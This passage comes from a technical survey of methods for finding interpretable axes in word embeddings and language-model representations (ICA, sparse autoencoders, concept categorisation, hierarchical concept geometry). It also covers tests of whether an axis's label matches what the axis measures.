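| ZCA | whitened vectors closest to the originals | 1.04 |
| PCA | largest variance | 1.13 |
| varimax | few large coordinates per word | 1.26 |
| ICA | scores far from a normal distribution | 1.57 |

The four embeddings differ only by rotation, so the ratios differ only because each method puts different words at the top of its axes. ICA's top words form much tighter groups, while the top words on the ZCA axes are hardly closer to each other than to the intruder.

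ICA's lead over varimax is harder to explain, because both methods look for non-normal axes. Varimax's use of fourth powers may make its axes depend too heavily on a few extreme words. The number of iterations could also matter, since ICA's ratio rose from 1.42 after 100 iterations to 1.55 after 10,000.

Human judgements point the same way, since the people in Musil and Mareček's test also did better on ICA axes than on raw ones.

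### The same axes in seven languages?

Yamagiwa and colleagues also claim that the ICA axes are nearly universal. They applied ICA separately to fastText embeddings of English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. ICA doesn't put the axes in any particular order, so they had to match them across languages. They used translation pairs to correlate each English axis with each axis of another language, then matched the axes greedily, starting with the highest correlation. The best-matched axes represented first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants, and meals. PCA axes matched much less well.

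Some axes matched between word embeddings and image models. One axis in an image model responded to bottles and beers, and the matching axis in fastText had high scores for *beer*, *bottle* and *wine*. That image model was trained on captions as well as pictures, but two of the other image models also aligned well with fastText.

These comparisons show the 100 best-matched axes, and the heatmaps show only five words for each. A translation test is more demanding because it uses all 300 axes. For each English test word, Yamagiwa and colleagues found the nearest of 50,000 words in Spanish, French, German, Italian or Russian, and counted how often it was a correct translation. They compared ICA and PCA with two maps fitted to translation pairs, one by least squares, which can use any matrix, and one by the Procrustes method, which can use only a rotation. They repeated the test after multiplying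 each language's vectors by a different random matrix, which rotates and stretches the space.

| % correct | separately trained | after random matrices | already aligned | after random matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| least squares | 84.7 | 55.3 | 78.9 | 51.4 |
| Procrustes | 85.0 | 18.7 | 78.4 | 20.2 |
| ICA | 19.5 | 18.6 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| PCA | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.4 |

Guessing would be right about 0.002% of the time, so 19.5% accuracy is strong evidence that the languages share many ICA axes. ICA found the axes without the translation pairs, which were used only to match them. But least squares translates 84.7% of the words correctly from the same embeddings, so the languages share far more than a one-to-one matching of ICA axes captures. "Nearly universal" may fairly describe the best-matched axes, but it is too strong for the full set.

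PCA scores near zero because its axes do not pair up across languages. When several directions have almost the same variance, slight differences between two embeddings can change the order of those directions or mix them. The PCA vectors still contain as much information as the ICA vectors, since they are rotations of them.

ICA is unaffected by the random matrices because its whitening step undoes any stretching, and its search for non-normal axes then undoes the rotation. Procrustes cannot undo stretching, so its accuracy drops sharply. The drop would probably be much smaller if the vectors were whitened first. Least squares is more accurate than ICA in every column, though by only 8 points in the last.

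Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest that ICA does better on the aligned embeddings because they are already aligned, but some other difference between the two sets of vectors, such as their training text, is a more likely cause. In their own results, ICA still translates 43.3% of the words after random matrices destroy the alignment.

### Putting the axes in order

ICA returns its axes in an arbitrary order, which makes 300 of them tedious to read. *Axis Tour* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2024) reorders them so that neighbouring axes have related meanings. It represents each axis by the average vector of its top 100 words, then orders the axes by solving a travelling salesman problem for the shortest round trip, with 1 minus cosine similarity as the distance. On a GloVe embedding, one stretch goes from Russia through Poland, Germany, France, Canada and Australia to the English counties,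 and then to football.

The average cosine between neighbours on the tour is 0.244, compared with 0.017 when the axes are sorted by skewness, a measure of how lopsided their scores are. A higher average is expected because the tour maximises these cosines. As a more independent check, the researchers showed the top words to four GPT models, which also more often judged the next axis on the tour to be the related one. The tour cannot bring all similar axes together because each axis has only two neighbours.

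Merging neighbouring axes can also shorten an ordered list. Axis Tour adds up their scores with weights proportional to the cube root of each axis's skewness, so an axis with skewness 8 gets twice the weight of an axis with skewness 1. The merged axes matched or beat the same number of PCA or ICA axes on most tests of analogies, similarity and categorisation.

Aida and Bollegala (2025), in *SCDTour*, adapt this method to track changes in meaning. They train one word2vec embedding on older texts and one on newer texts, then rotate them into alignment. A word whose two vectors differ a lot has probably changed its meaning. To decide which axes to place next to each other, SCDTour also considers how useful they are for detecting change:

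cost(i, j) = λ · |Imp(i) − Imp(j)| + (1 − λ) · (1 − cos(v_i, v_j))

Here v_i is the average vector of the top words on axis i, and Imp(i) is the loss in performance when axis i is removed. With λ = 0, this is Axis Tour. (The published formula has the cosine itself in the last term, but minimising that would put dissimilar axes side by side.)

Between the two periods, *graft* went from a gardening term to a medical one. With the original 200 axes merged into 20 and λ = 0.25, the top words on its highest axis are *pear, vine, tree, elm, pendulous* in the older texts and *respiratory, chronic, infection, pulmonary, renal* in the newer ones. The newer words are medical, but none is about transplants. With λ = 0, the newer axis fits better because its top word is *transplant*, but the gardening sense is lost.

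With 20, 50 or 100 axes, SCDTour's change scores agreed better with human ratings than those of PCA, ICA or plain Axis Tour. If Aida and Bollegala computed the importance values on the same words they tested on, some of this advantage comes from fitting those values to the test words. With five axes, no method gave coherent top words, presumably because each axis had to combine too many meanings. The experiments covered only English.

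### More axes than dimensions

ICA can find at most 300 axes in a 300-dimensional embedding, and a vocabulary surely has more than 300 topics. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses PCA and ICA as baselines on satellite data to test whether better axes are enough or an embedding needs many more axes than dimensions.

Sparse coding provides the extra axes. It describes each word with a long vector that is mostly zeros. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui and colleagues look for a table of axes D and a sparse vector a for each word x that minimise

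the sum over words of ( |x − Da|² + λ · (sum of the absolute values in a) ) + τ · |D|²

The first term is the error in rebuilding the word's vector from its active axes. The second adds a penalty for every active axis. The third prevents the method from reducing that penalty by making the axes longer and the coordinates smaller.

Suppose an embedding has two dimensions and D contains the axes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two axes can rebuild a word at (0.6, 0.8) with coordinates of 0.6 and 0.8, which sum to 1.4. The third axis can rebuild it alone with a coordinate of 1. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.14 for the first two axes and 0.10 for the third, so using the third is better. Its best coordinate is 0.95, because lowering it from 1 reduces the penalty by more than the error it adds. Sparse codes therefore usually rebuild words only approximately.

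Faruqui and colleagues turned 300-dimensional GloVe vectors into sparse vectors with 3,000 axes. In these vectors, 91% of the values were zero, so each word still had about 270 active axes. Across four embeddings, people found the intruder 71% of the time on the sparse axes and 57% on the original ones. The test used only the 25 axes with the largest variance in each embedding, so it gives little evidence about the rest.

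### Coulson = 0.85 hacking

The axes that sparse coding learns still need names. Templeton (2020), in *Word Equations*, avoids this step by using the vectors of 3,000 ordinary words as the axes, together with 11 grammatical ones. Leaving out the grammatical terms, one equation begins

carbon = 0.79 nitrogen + 0.30 fossil + 0.13 wood + 0.11 global + 0.10 atoms + …

On average, a word has only 20 nonzero coordinates. Some equations reflect the training text more than the word's meaning. *Coulson*, for example, is 0.85 *hacking*, presumably because of the British phone-hacking scandal involving the newspaper editor Andy Coulson.

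Templeton tested randomly chosen axes. People found the intruder 31% of the time with raw fastText, 77% with Faruqui and colleagues' method and 80% with words as axes. Showing them the axis's word as a hint raised the 80% to 84%, so the labels help. But these labels can be misleading. A classifier for film reviews treated the *shall* axis as a sign of praise. The axis's top words are *henceforth, herein, hereafter, thereof* and *hereby*, so it seems to measure a formal, old-fashioned tone, which angry reviewers probably avoid.

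Sparsity also has drawbacks. The share of correct analogies fell from 88% to 20%, partly because the equations rebuild the vectors imperfectly. Similar words can also get very different equations, since a small change in a vector may change which combination of axes is optimal.

### From word vectors to language models

Sparse coding has to solve a separate optimisation problem for every new word. A sparse autoencoder learns a small neural network that computes the sparse vector directly. In *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017), the network has two steps:

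z = f(xW₁ + b₁)

x̃ = zW₂ + b₂

The first step turns a 300-dimensional word vector x into 1,000 values, and f cuts each of them off below 0 and above 1. The second step tries to rebuild x from them. The loss combines three terms:

|x − x̃|² + λ₁ · (penalty for axes that are too active on average) + λ₂ · (sum of z(1 − z) over the axes)

with the first and last terms averaged over all words. The average penalty alone is not enough, because an axis could satisfy it by being slightly active for every word. The last term discourages this. It costs nothing when a value is 0 or 1 and most when it is 0.5, so it pushes the axes to be clearly on or off. The active axes for *internet* include one with the top words *windows, users, user, software, server* and another with *wireless, telephone, cellular, cable, broadband*.

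Templeton later co-wrote *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), which used the same kind of network to decompose the internal states of a language model. Sparse autoencoders have since become the standard tool for finding interpretable "features", but they take a lot of computing power. Liu and Han (2026) report in *ICA Lens* that Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, took over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

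Liu and Han therefore returned to ICA and applied it to three small language models. A classifier limited to a few axes did about as well with ICA's as with those of public sparse autoencoders, and better than with PCA's. Switching off a few ICA axes also disrupted the intended category more selectively than switching off a few autoencoder axes, although the autoencoders matched or outperformed ICA as the number of axes grew. ICA and the autoencoders find related but different directions, since most ICA axes have only a moderately similar counterpart among the autoencoder's.

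Annotators gave confident labels to 127 of 150 randomly chosen ICA axes. A second expert then wrote sentences that should or shouldn't activate each axis, and found support for 121 of the 127 labels and partial support for the other six. On the axis labelled "After", for example, *after* in *The puppy ran after the ball* scored −22.7, while *through* in the same position scored 1.5. This test gives much stronger evidence than a list of top words, because it checks the labels against new sentences. But the annotators did not label axes from PCA or a randomly initialised model in the same way, so it is unclear how much of this success is due to ICA.

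Some of the axes track spelling rather than meaning. In the stored token vectors of Qwen 3.5, *king* and *queen* share an axis that Liu and Han call "Royal", but *queen* also scores high on "Letter Q" and *king* on "Letter K". The labels of sparse autoencoder features also need checking. A public website describes one feature in Gemma as positive affirmations and encouragement, but Liu and Han think it tracks stories about women. Its activation was 99.5 for a sentence about a woman who is passionate about books, travel, beauty and cheese. It fell to 77.0 when they made the person a man, and to 40.8 when they also changed the interests to cars, football and video games. Changing the interests lowered the activation more than changing the gender did, so neither label fully describes the feature.

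## Sorting words into categories

Once an embedding has named axes, a program can use them to sort words. Researchers call this concept categorisation, a name that covers three tasks:

- Assignment starts from a list of categories and chooses one for each word. The program scores the word on every category axis and picks the axis with the largest score.
- Retrieval starts from one category and looks for its members. The program ranks the vocabulary on that category's axis and takes the top of the list, as Şenel and colleagues did with the held-out SEMCAT words.
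- Clustering has no named categories. The program groups words whose vectors are close together, and researchers compare the groups with human categories afterwards.

An axis that works well for retrieval can still work badly for assignment, because assignment compares scores across axes. Suppose *violin* scores 2 on an instruments axis and 1.5 on a furniture axis. If we multiply every furniture score by 10, the ranking on that axis stays the same, so retrieval finds the same words. But *violin* now scores 15 on furniture, so assignment assigns it to furniture. Clustering, like the word similarity tests, compares whole vectors, so it can't show that any axis has a meaning.

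### Five words out of six

The usual score for clustering is purity. Each cluster stands for whichever category is most common in it, and purity is the share of words that match their cluster's category:

purity = (1/N) · sum over clusters of (number of words from the cluster's most common category)

An algorithm might sort three birds, *robin*, *owl* and *crane*, and three tools, *hammer*, *saw* and *drill*, into two clusters. It puts *robin* and *owl* in the first and *crane* with the tools in the second, perhaps because many texts mention the cranes on building sites. Two words in the first cluster and three in the second belong to their cluster's most common category, so purity is 5/6, or 0.83.

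That is less impressive than it sounds. Of the ten ways to split six words into two groups of three, one is perfect and nine have a purity of 0.67, so random splits average 0.70. Purity also tends to rise with the number of clusters, reaching 1 when every word has its own cluster. *Categorization in the Wild* (2019) therefore also reports collocation, which finds the largest number of words from each true category that share a cluster, adds up these numbers, and divides by the total number of words. With six one-word clusters, collocation is only 0.33.

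Most embedding studies fix the number of clusters in advance. *Don't count, predict!* (Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski, 2014) follows the common practice of setting it to the true number of categories, which gives the algorithm part of the answer.

### Reading a category off the largest number

The clearest test of how well axes assign words to categories uses WordNet, which places every word sense in one of 45 broad categories called supersenses, such as animal, event or verbs of motion. *Changing the Basis of Contextual Representations with Explicit Semantics* (Ficsor and Berend, 2021) built an axis for each supersense and checked how often a word's largest coordinate was on the axis for its correct supersense.

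They learned the axes from SemCor, an English corpus with hand-labelled word senses, using contextual embeddings from BERT and similar models. After whitening the vectors, they turned Hellinger distances into signed weights, much as Şenel and colleagues did with Bhattacharyya distances. In one version, they first converted the embeddings into sparse vectors with 3,000 axes.

The method multiplies a word's coordinate for each supersense by 1 + f, where f is larger for supersenses that are common in SemCor, and then picks the supersense with the largest result. If a word's coordinate is 0.050 for a rare supersense with f = 0.02 and 0.040 for a common one with f = 0.40, the adjusted values are 0.051 and 0.056, so the method picks the common one. Some predictions therefore depend on how common a supersense is as well as on the word's position.

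The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for 6,798 labelled words from four other collections:

| | BERT | DistilBERT | SenseBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| largest coordinate, original vectors | 65.0 | 64.4 | 66.1 |
| largest coordinate, sparse vectors | 69.5 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| largest coordinate, sparse vectors weighted by PMI | 65.2 | 68.0 | 74.2 |
| PCA to 45 axes, then logistic regression | 57.5 | 61.5 | 68.6 |
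| logistic regression on original vectors | 74.0 | 74.5 | 79.5 |

SenseBERT has an advantage because its training included supersenses. Unlike the POLAR scores on language tasks, these results depend on the 45 labels, so shuffling them would sharply reduce accuracy.

The test is still easier than it looks, because nearly all adjectives share one supersense and all adverbs another, so the program only has to recognise their part of speech. The test sentences are new, but many of their words probably also occur in SemCor. No baseline simply gives each word its most frequent supersense in SemCor regardless of context, so it is hard to tell how much the axes improve on that method.

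Logistic regression, which Ficsor and Berend present as an uninterpretable upper limit, also computes one weighted sum per supersense and picks the largest. It therefore provides 45 labelled axes too, and they are more accurate, but their weights have no direct link to the distribution of a category's words.

Two axes with the same label can also order words quite differently. For each supersense, Ficsor and Berend compared their axis with the PMI-weighted one. For BERT, the average rank correlation was only 0.35, although the two methods differed by four points in accuracy. Accurate assignment requires each word to score highest on the right axis, which leaves much of the ordering further down each axis undetermined.

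The correct category for a word can be debatable. Ficsor and Berend applied axes learned from English to a German version of the saying "Your best teacher is your last mistake". The expected supersense for *Lehrer* (teacher) was cognition, presumably because a mistake isn't a person. The largest coordinate was person, and cognition ranked third.

### A network instead of an axis

A weighted sum can only rise in one direction along an axis, so it can't peak in the middle, where the car words cluster on axis 133. A neural network can respond to a middle range or to a combination of values. Schwarzenberg, Raithel and Harbecke, in *Neural Vector Conceptualization for Word Vector Space Interpretation*, trained a three-layer network to turn a word2vec vector into activations for 637 concepts. A word can activate several concepts at once, so *chair* can be both furniture and a seat.

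The training labels came from the Microsoft Concept Graph, a huge automatically built collection of "is a" relations. To find good examples, Schwarzenberg and colleagues scored each word i and concept c by

rep(i, c) = P(c | i) · P(i | c)

The product is high when the word and the concept suggest each other. *Chair* is a few thousand times more representative of furniture than *car* is.

On a held-out tenth of the data, 43% of the concepts the network assigned were correct, but it found only 16% of the correct ones. The F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.22 overall, 0.81 for *province*, 0.76 for *choreographer* and 0 for *location*, *legend*, *dish* and *meal*. Schwarzenberg and colleagues suggest that concepts with sharp boundaries are easier, but they have no explanation for the zero scores for *dish* and *meal*. The threshold may be part of the problem, since a concept counted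 only if its activation exceeded 0.5, and many sensible concepts for *listening* stayed below that.

They compared the network with a simpler method that takes the cosine between a word and the name of each concept. For *listening*, the network switched off unrelated concepts such as *personality* and *filling*, which the cosine method rated as close. It also switched off *speaker* and *phone*, which are reasonable concepts for *listening*. But the network was trained on thousands of labelled examples and the cosine method used none, so the comparison can't show that the non-linear part helps. Showing that would require a linear classifier trained on the same examples. The network also has no single direction for a concept, so there is no axis to inspect.

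### Samba, casuarina and other test words

A few small datasets dominate research on clustering. The last two columns give the purity that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Word Embedding Models*, measured for embeddings trained on the same Wikipedia text:

| dataset | words | categories | skip-gram | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almuhareb–Poesio (AP) | 402 nouns | 21 | 68.2% | 61.4% |
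| Battig | 5,321 | 56 | 46.6% | 43.6% |
| BLESS | 200 nouns | 17 | 81.0% | 82.0% |
| ESSLLI 2008, nouns | 44 | 6 | – | – |
| ESSLLI 2008, verbs | 45 | 9 | – | – |

Dataset sizes vary between papers. *Embedding Compression with Isotropic Iterative Quantization* (2020) lists 5,231 words for Battig, while Baroni and colleagues use a version with 83 words in 10 categories, so Battig scores from different papers may not be comparable.

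Wang and colleagues conclude that skip-gram and two of its relatives did better than the other embeddings on all three datasets they tested. Their figures contradict this for BLESS, where GloVe tied for first place, ahead of skip-gram by two words out of 200.

Baroni and Lenci (2011), in *How we BLESSed distributional semantic evaluation*, point out that AP classifies *samba* as a tree. Samba is a tree, but the word usually refers to the dance, so a program that groups *samba* with *ball* is marked wrong for following ordinary usage. AP also includes the rare tree *casuarina*, which some embeddings lack. For their own dataset, BLESS, they chose concrete nouns, avoided ambiguous ones, and included both typical and atypical members of each category, such as *robin* and *penguin* for birds. These choices make BLESS fairer than AP, but they also make its words easier to categorize than ordinary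 vocabulary.

The score also depends on the clustering algorithm. K-means starts with initial centres, assigns each word to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its words, and repeats. Different initial centres can give different clusters, so *Distilling Semantic Concept Embeddings from Contrastively Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2023) averages ten runs. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* runs two algorithms and keeps the one with the higher purity, so it uses the correct answers to help choose the algorithm.

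*Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) starts k-means from the average vectors of the true categories. On the ESSLLI nouns, every embedding then scored 100%. This shows that k-means stays at the right answer when it starts there, but not whether it would find that answer unaided.

Overlapping categories are hard to separate even with good vectors. In *Joint Embeddings of Hierarchical Categories and Entities* (2016), clustering merged algebra with geometry. The embedding also had a vector for each category, so the program could instead assign each word to the category with the nearest vector. On the Battig dataset, the two approaches did about equally well, with a purity of 89% for clustering and 87% for assignment.

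### Is a penguin a mistake?

Purity treats every word as a full member of exactly one category. Psychologists have collected evidence against this assumption since the 1970s. In Eleanor Rosch's studies, people rated some members of a category as better examples than others. They rated oranges as much more typical fruit than squash, for instance. Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg found that membership can also be a matter of degree. A penguin is certainly a bird, though an atypical one, but people may disagree about whether a plaster is clothing.

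The label "birds" doesn't specify whether an axis is supposed to measure typicality or membership, and we need to know which to judge its scores. *Penguin* should score well below *robin* on a typicality axis, but a low score for *penguin* is an error if the axis is supposed to measure membership.

Theories of concepts also suggest different decision rules. According to prototype theory, people compare a new item with a summary of the category, such as an average member. According to exemplar theory, they compare it with particular members they remember. Suppose *ship* and *ferry* are both at (4, 0), while *jet* and *glider* are both at (0, 4). Their average is (2, 2). Two new words give opposite results:

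| | distance to the average | distance to the nearest member | score on the axis through the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| passenger (2, 2) | 0 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| canoe (4.5, −0.5) | 3.54 | 0.71 | 2.83 |

The prototype rule ranks *passenger* above *canoe*, and the exemplar rule does the reverse. The axis can't separate the two words because both score 2.83 on it, as do the four original vehicles. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026) describes a related theory in which a concept is a region of a space, with typical examples near its centre. A region can exclude *passenger* even when a score on one axis can't.

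People also form categories for a purpose. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou studied categories such as things to save from a burning house, which might include children, photographs and a passport. These have little in common in ordinary text, so we have no reason to expect them to cluster. Wang and colleagues give the example of *lemon, sun, banana, blueberry, ocean* and *iris*. We can sort these by colour, with the first three together, or separate the four plants from the sun and the ocean. Both groupings are sensible, but if the answer key uses colour, the plant grouping has a purity of 0.5, the lowest possible here with two clusters.

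### Good boundaries, poor typicality

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with the human ratings of Rosch and of McCloskey and Glucksberg, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They clustered the items with k-means and measured agreement with the human categories by adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for random groups and 1 for a perfect match. Stored token vectors averaged about 0.45. The best layer of each model reached about 0.55, but this figure favours the models because the layer was chosen by its agreement with the human categories. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times its size. Word2vec and GloVe were also competitive.

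Human typicality ratings were correlated with the cosine between each item and the name of its category, such as *robin* and *bird*. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and about 0.25 to 0.40 for the embeddings and models designed to represent meaning, but below 0.15 for most models that generate text.

But the cosine with a category's name may be a poor measure of typicality. The word *bird* has its own patterns of use, and a measure based on prototype theory would compare *robin* with the average bird instead. A low correlation also doesn't mean that a model lacks the information. Xu and colleagues found that LLaMA3-70B's internal states matched human category structure better than static embeddings did when the prompt set up a suitable context. They also found that these states supported categorisation by both prototypes and exemplars. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*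 (2025) reports that, in Italian, models were better at picking the more typical of two category members when the two differed more in how readily people named them.

Shani and colleagues also argue that language models compress meaning more aggressively than people do. They score a grouping by

information needed to specify items by cluster + average squared distance from each item to its cluster's centre

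where lower is better, and find that the models' clusters beat human categories. But k-means works by reducing exactly these squared distances. With the same number of clusters, it should do better on the second term than almost any grouping that people made for other reasons. The result would therefore be likely even if models and people represented the items in the same way.

### Dogs, animals and tails

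As the *passenger* example shows, words from different categories can have similar vectors because they appear in similar contexts. *Guitarist* and *guitar* both appear near *band*, *song* and *played*, and the training objective includes no information that one is a person and the other an instrument. An axis built from instruments will therefore give high scores to words that appear in these contexts, including *guitarist*, just as the weapons axis gave *soldier* a high score.

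Human ratings of similarity can hide the problem because they mix different relations. Baroni and Lenci discuss WordSim-353, a popular set of rated word pairs. Among the 174 pairs rated above the median, 28 link a word to a broader or narrower term and 30 link two members of a category, but 92 are related only by topic. An embedding can match such ratings well without distinguishing the relation between *dog* and *animal* from the one between *dog* and *tail*.

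Clustering tests rarely expose this either. Every noun in the BLESS clustering task belongs to one of the 17 classes, so the task can't show whether a program would wrongly group *guitarist* with the instruments. The full BLESS dataset is more useful, because it lists different kinds of related words for each noun. For *alligator*, these include *lizard* (another member of its category), *animal* (a broader category), *mouth* (a part), *aquatic* (a property) and *swim* (an activity), along with random words. Researchers can then see which kinds of related words an embedding places closest to the noun. The equivalent test for a category axis would rank the animals together with related non-members such as *tail*, *leash* and *vet*.

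### Animals, mammals and nonsense

Most words belong to categories at several levels. An owl is a bird, an animal and an organism, and assigning the word only to the category with the largest coordinate hides this. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that each category has a vector, and that a subcategory's vector is its parent's vector plus one perpendicular to it. If *animal* is at (2, 0), *mammal* could be at (2, 1) and *bird* at (2, −1). Moving from *bird* to *mammal* then changes the kind of animal without making the word less of an animal. Sibling categories form the corners of a shape, such as a triangle when there are three.

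Park and colleagues estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3, using whitened vectors from the table that each model uses to choose the next token. They found the predicted right angles. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the same pattern for nonsense categories filled with random objects, for *joy* and *sadness*, and for a table of untrained random vectors.

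Whitening explains much of this. With a few thousand dimensions, it leaves most token vectors almost at right angles. Suppose **a**, **b** and **c** are exactly perpendicular and have length 1, and we invent a category with these three members. Its average is **m** = (**a** + **b** + **c**)/3. Then **m**·**a** = 1/3 and **m**·**m** = 1/3, so

**m** · (**a** − **m**) = 0

The step from the category to its member is perpendicular to the category, whatever the three words mean.

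Comparing real parents with shuffled ones is not a sufficient test, because a made-up parent that contains the child's words would pass as easily as a real one. If a child and a random parent have perpendicular vectors of equal length, the cosine between the parent vector and the step from parent to child is −0.71, so the shuffled pairs look very different from the real ones.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer an explanation with a more testable prediction. They found that words closer together in WordNet's hierarchy occur together more often, after correcting for frequency. Suppose *bird*, *fish*, *flower* and *tree* have a similarity of 1 with themselves, 0.5 within the animal or plant pair, and 0.2 across the pairs. The strength of each pattern is its eigenvalue for this table of similarities:

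| pattern over bird, fish, flower, tree | calculation | strength |
|---|---|---|
| all the same (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 | 1.9 |
| animals against plants (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 | 1.1 |
| bird against fish (1, −1, 0, 0) | 1 − 0.5 | 0.5 |

The broad division therefore comes before the finer one. Nava and Wyart tested this order on 15-word trees from WordNet, using up to 5,000 trees for each top category. Both word2vec and the output vectors of Gemma 2B matched the predicted patterns much better than they did after the researchers shuffled the words. This result is more convincing than the right angles because it depends on which word has which vector. It also suggests that a model's vectors can form a neat hierarchy just because of which words occur together, without a special mechanism for categories.

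Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested whether such directions affect what models say. They learned linear maps from the internal state for a child, such as *Tokyo*, to the later state for its parent, *Japan*, and used them to find a direction for each parent. They learned the maps on some branches of a hierarchy and tested them on others, for example training on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on Asia and Africa. They used only relations that the model had answered correctly in a multiple-choice test. For Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over five subject areas:

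| | correct parent | successful change of parent |
|---|---|---|
| average of the children | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| support vector machine | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| child-to-parent map | 0.75 | 0.56 |

To change a parent, researchers subtracted one direction and added another. They counted a change as successful if the new parent became more probable than the old one, even if a third option was more probable than both. The new parent was the most probable of all the options in 31% of cases, compared with 1% before the change. Random directions of the same length succeeded in 0.14% of cases, so the effect depends on the direction. Changing the parent of the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco also moved it from Western Asia to Northern Africa and from Asia to Africa.

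Directions can score well on one measure and poorly on the other. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the directions identified 80% of parents but changed only 12% of answers. Sakata and colleagues conclude that a model does not necessarily use a direction that reveals a category. The directions can also indicate the wrong category. In Llama 3.1 8B, they correctly placed *dolphin* among the cetaceans, but at the next level up they placed it under fish instead of mammal.

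## Testing whether an axis means what its label says

Many of the good scores in the previous sections could be explained without assuming that the axis means what its label says. Researchers scored the SEMCAT axes against the same word lists they had used to build them, and the annotators in the POLAR test never judged whether a word was nearer the right pole. No single test rules out every such explanation, so researchers need several.

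### Six tests for a jobs axis

Suppose we want an axis for jobs. We list 100 job words, such as *nurse*, *plumber* and *lawyer*, and set 40 aside. The axis runs from the average vector of the vocabulary to the average of the other 60 job words. Its score is the chance that a random held-out job word ranks above a random word that isn't a job, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All the results in this table are invented:

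| test | mistaken conclusion it rules out | first axis | repaired axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Score held-out words | the axis finds jobs in general, when it only fits the words used to build it | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 2. Compare with random directions and shuffled labels | the score is high, when almost any axis would reach it | 95% of random directions score 0.25 to 0.75 | 95% score 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 3. Rebuild the axis from other job words | the result is about jobs, when it depends on one list | 0.90 | 0.80 |
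| 4. Check rival explanations | the axis measures jobs, when it measures something else that job words share | 0.90 against equally common nouns, 0.55 against other words for people | 0.79 against equally common words for people |
| 5. Retrain the embedding | the axis reflects the text, when it is an accident of one training run | – | word scores from new runs correlate at 0.93 |
| 6. Change or remove the axis | a program relies on the axis, when the information is merely there | – | the program finds 61% of sentences about work instead of 90% |

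The first axis fails the fourth test. *Neighbour*, *cousin* and *tourist* score nearly as high as *nurse*, so "people" would be a better label. The first three tests couldn't reveal this because few of their other words referred to people.

We repair the axis by running it from the average of other words for people to the average of the job words. We then repeat the tests from the first one, using new held-out words because we used the old ones to find the fault. The new axis scores lower because ranking job words above other words for people is harder. In the last test, removing the same number of random directions leaves the program at 88%, so most of the drop to 61% comes from losing the information about jobs.

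### What sixty random words can do

Held-out words matter more than one might expect. Take an idealised embedding with 300 independent, normally distributed numbers per word, and build an axis from the average of n random words. Each of these words is part of the average, which raises its own score by about 300/n. The scores of all words have a standard deviation of about √(300/n). The chance that one of the n words outranks some other word is therefore

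Φ( √(300 / 2n) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For 60 words, this is 0.94, although the words have nothing in common. On held-out words, the axis would score 0.5.

We can check the whole procedure by shuffling the labels. We call 100 random words "jobs", build an axis from 60 of them and test it on the other 40. A score well above 0.5 would suggest that test words had leaked into the axis. Testing random directions is a different comparison because it uses the real job words. These words lie close together, so even a random direction tends to put most of them on the same side. This is why the invented range in the table is so wide.

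In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a version of the shuffled-label test for contextual embeddings. They trained probes (small classifiers that predict a property from a vector) to identify parts of speech from ELMo, an early contextual embedding. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them.

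| probe | real tags (% correct) | random tags (% correct) | difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. The two probes are equally accurate on real tags, but the linear one gives better evidence about ELMo because it is worse at memorising. Memorising helps in this test because words from the training sentences recur in the test sentences. With static embeddings and held-out test words, memorising does not help. A control task would be more informative for Ficsor and Berend's supersense test, where many words probably did recur.

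Control tasks also have limits. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they reward pure memorising, because a word like *love* always has the same random tag even though it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the vectors came from a model with random weights, so this accuracy depends on the vectors as well as the probe. High selectivity is also weaker evidence than a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), suggests. The survey treats it as a sign that the vectors encode the property, but the "jobs" axis that actually measures people would also beat random labels easily.

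### Songs, stadiums and business cards

Even people who look at an axis's top examples can see a meaning that isn't there. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave BERT about 625,000 sentences from four collections and looked at the ten sentences from each with the highest values on one of its raw axes. On axis 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described events such as talks about a new football stadium. Those from novels were about people taking a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a pocket.

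Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was chosen at random or contained the sentences that scored highest along a direction. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from raw axes, 82% of those from random directions and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Across the four collections, a raw axis showed 2.5 different patterns on average.

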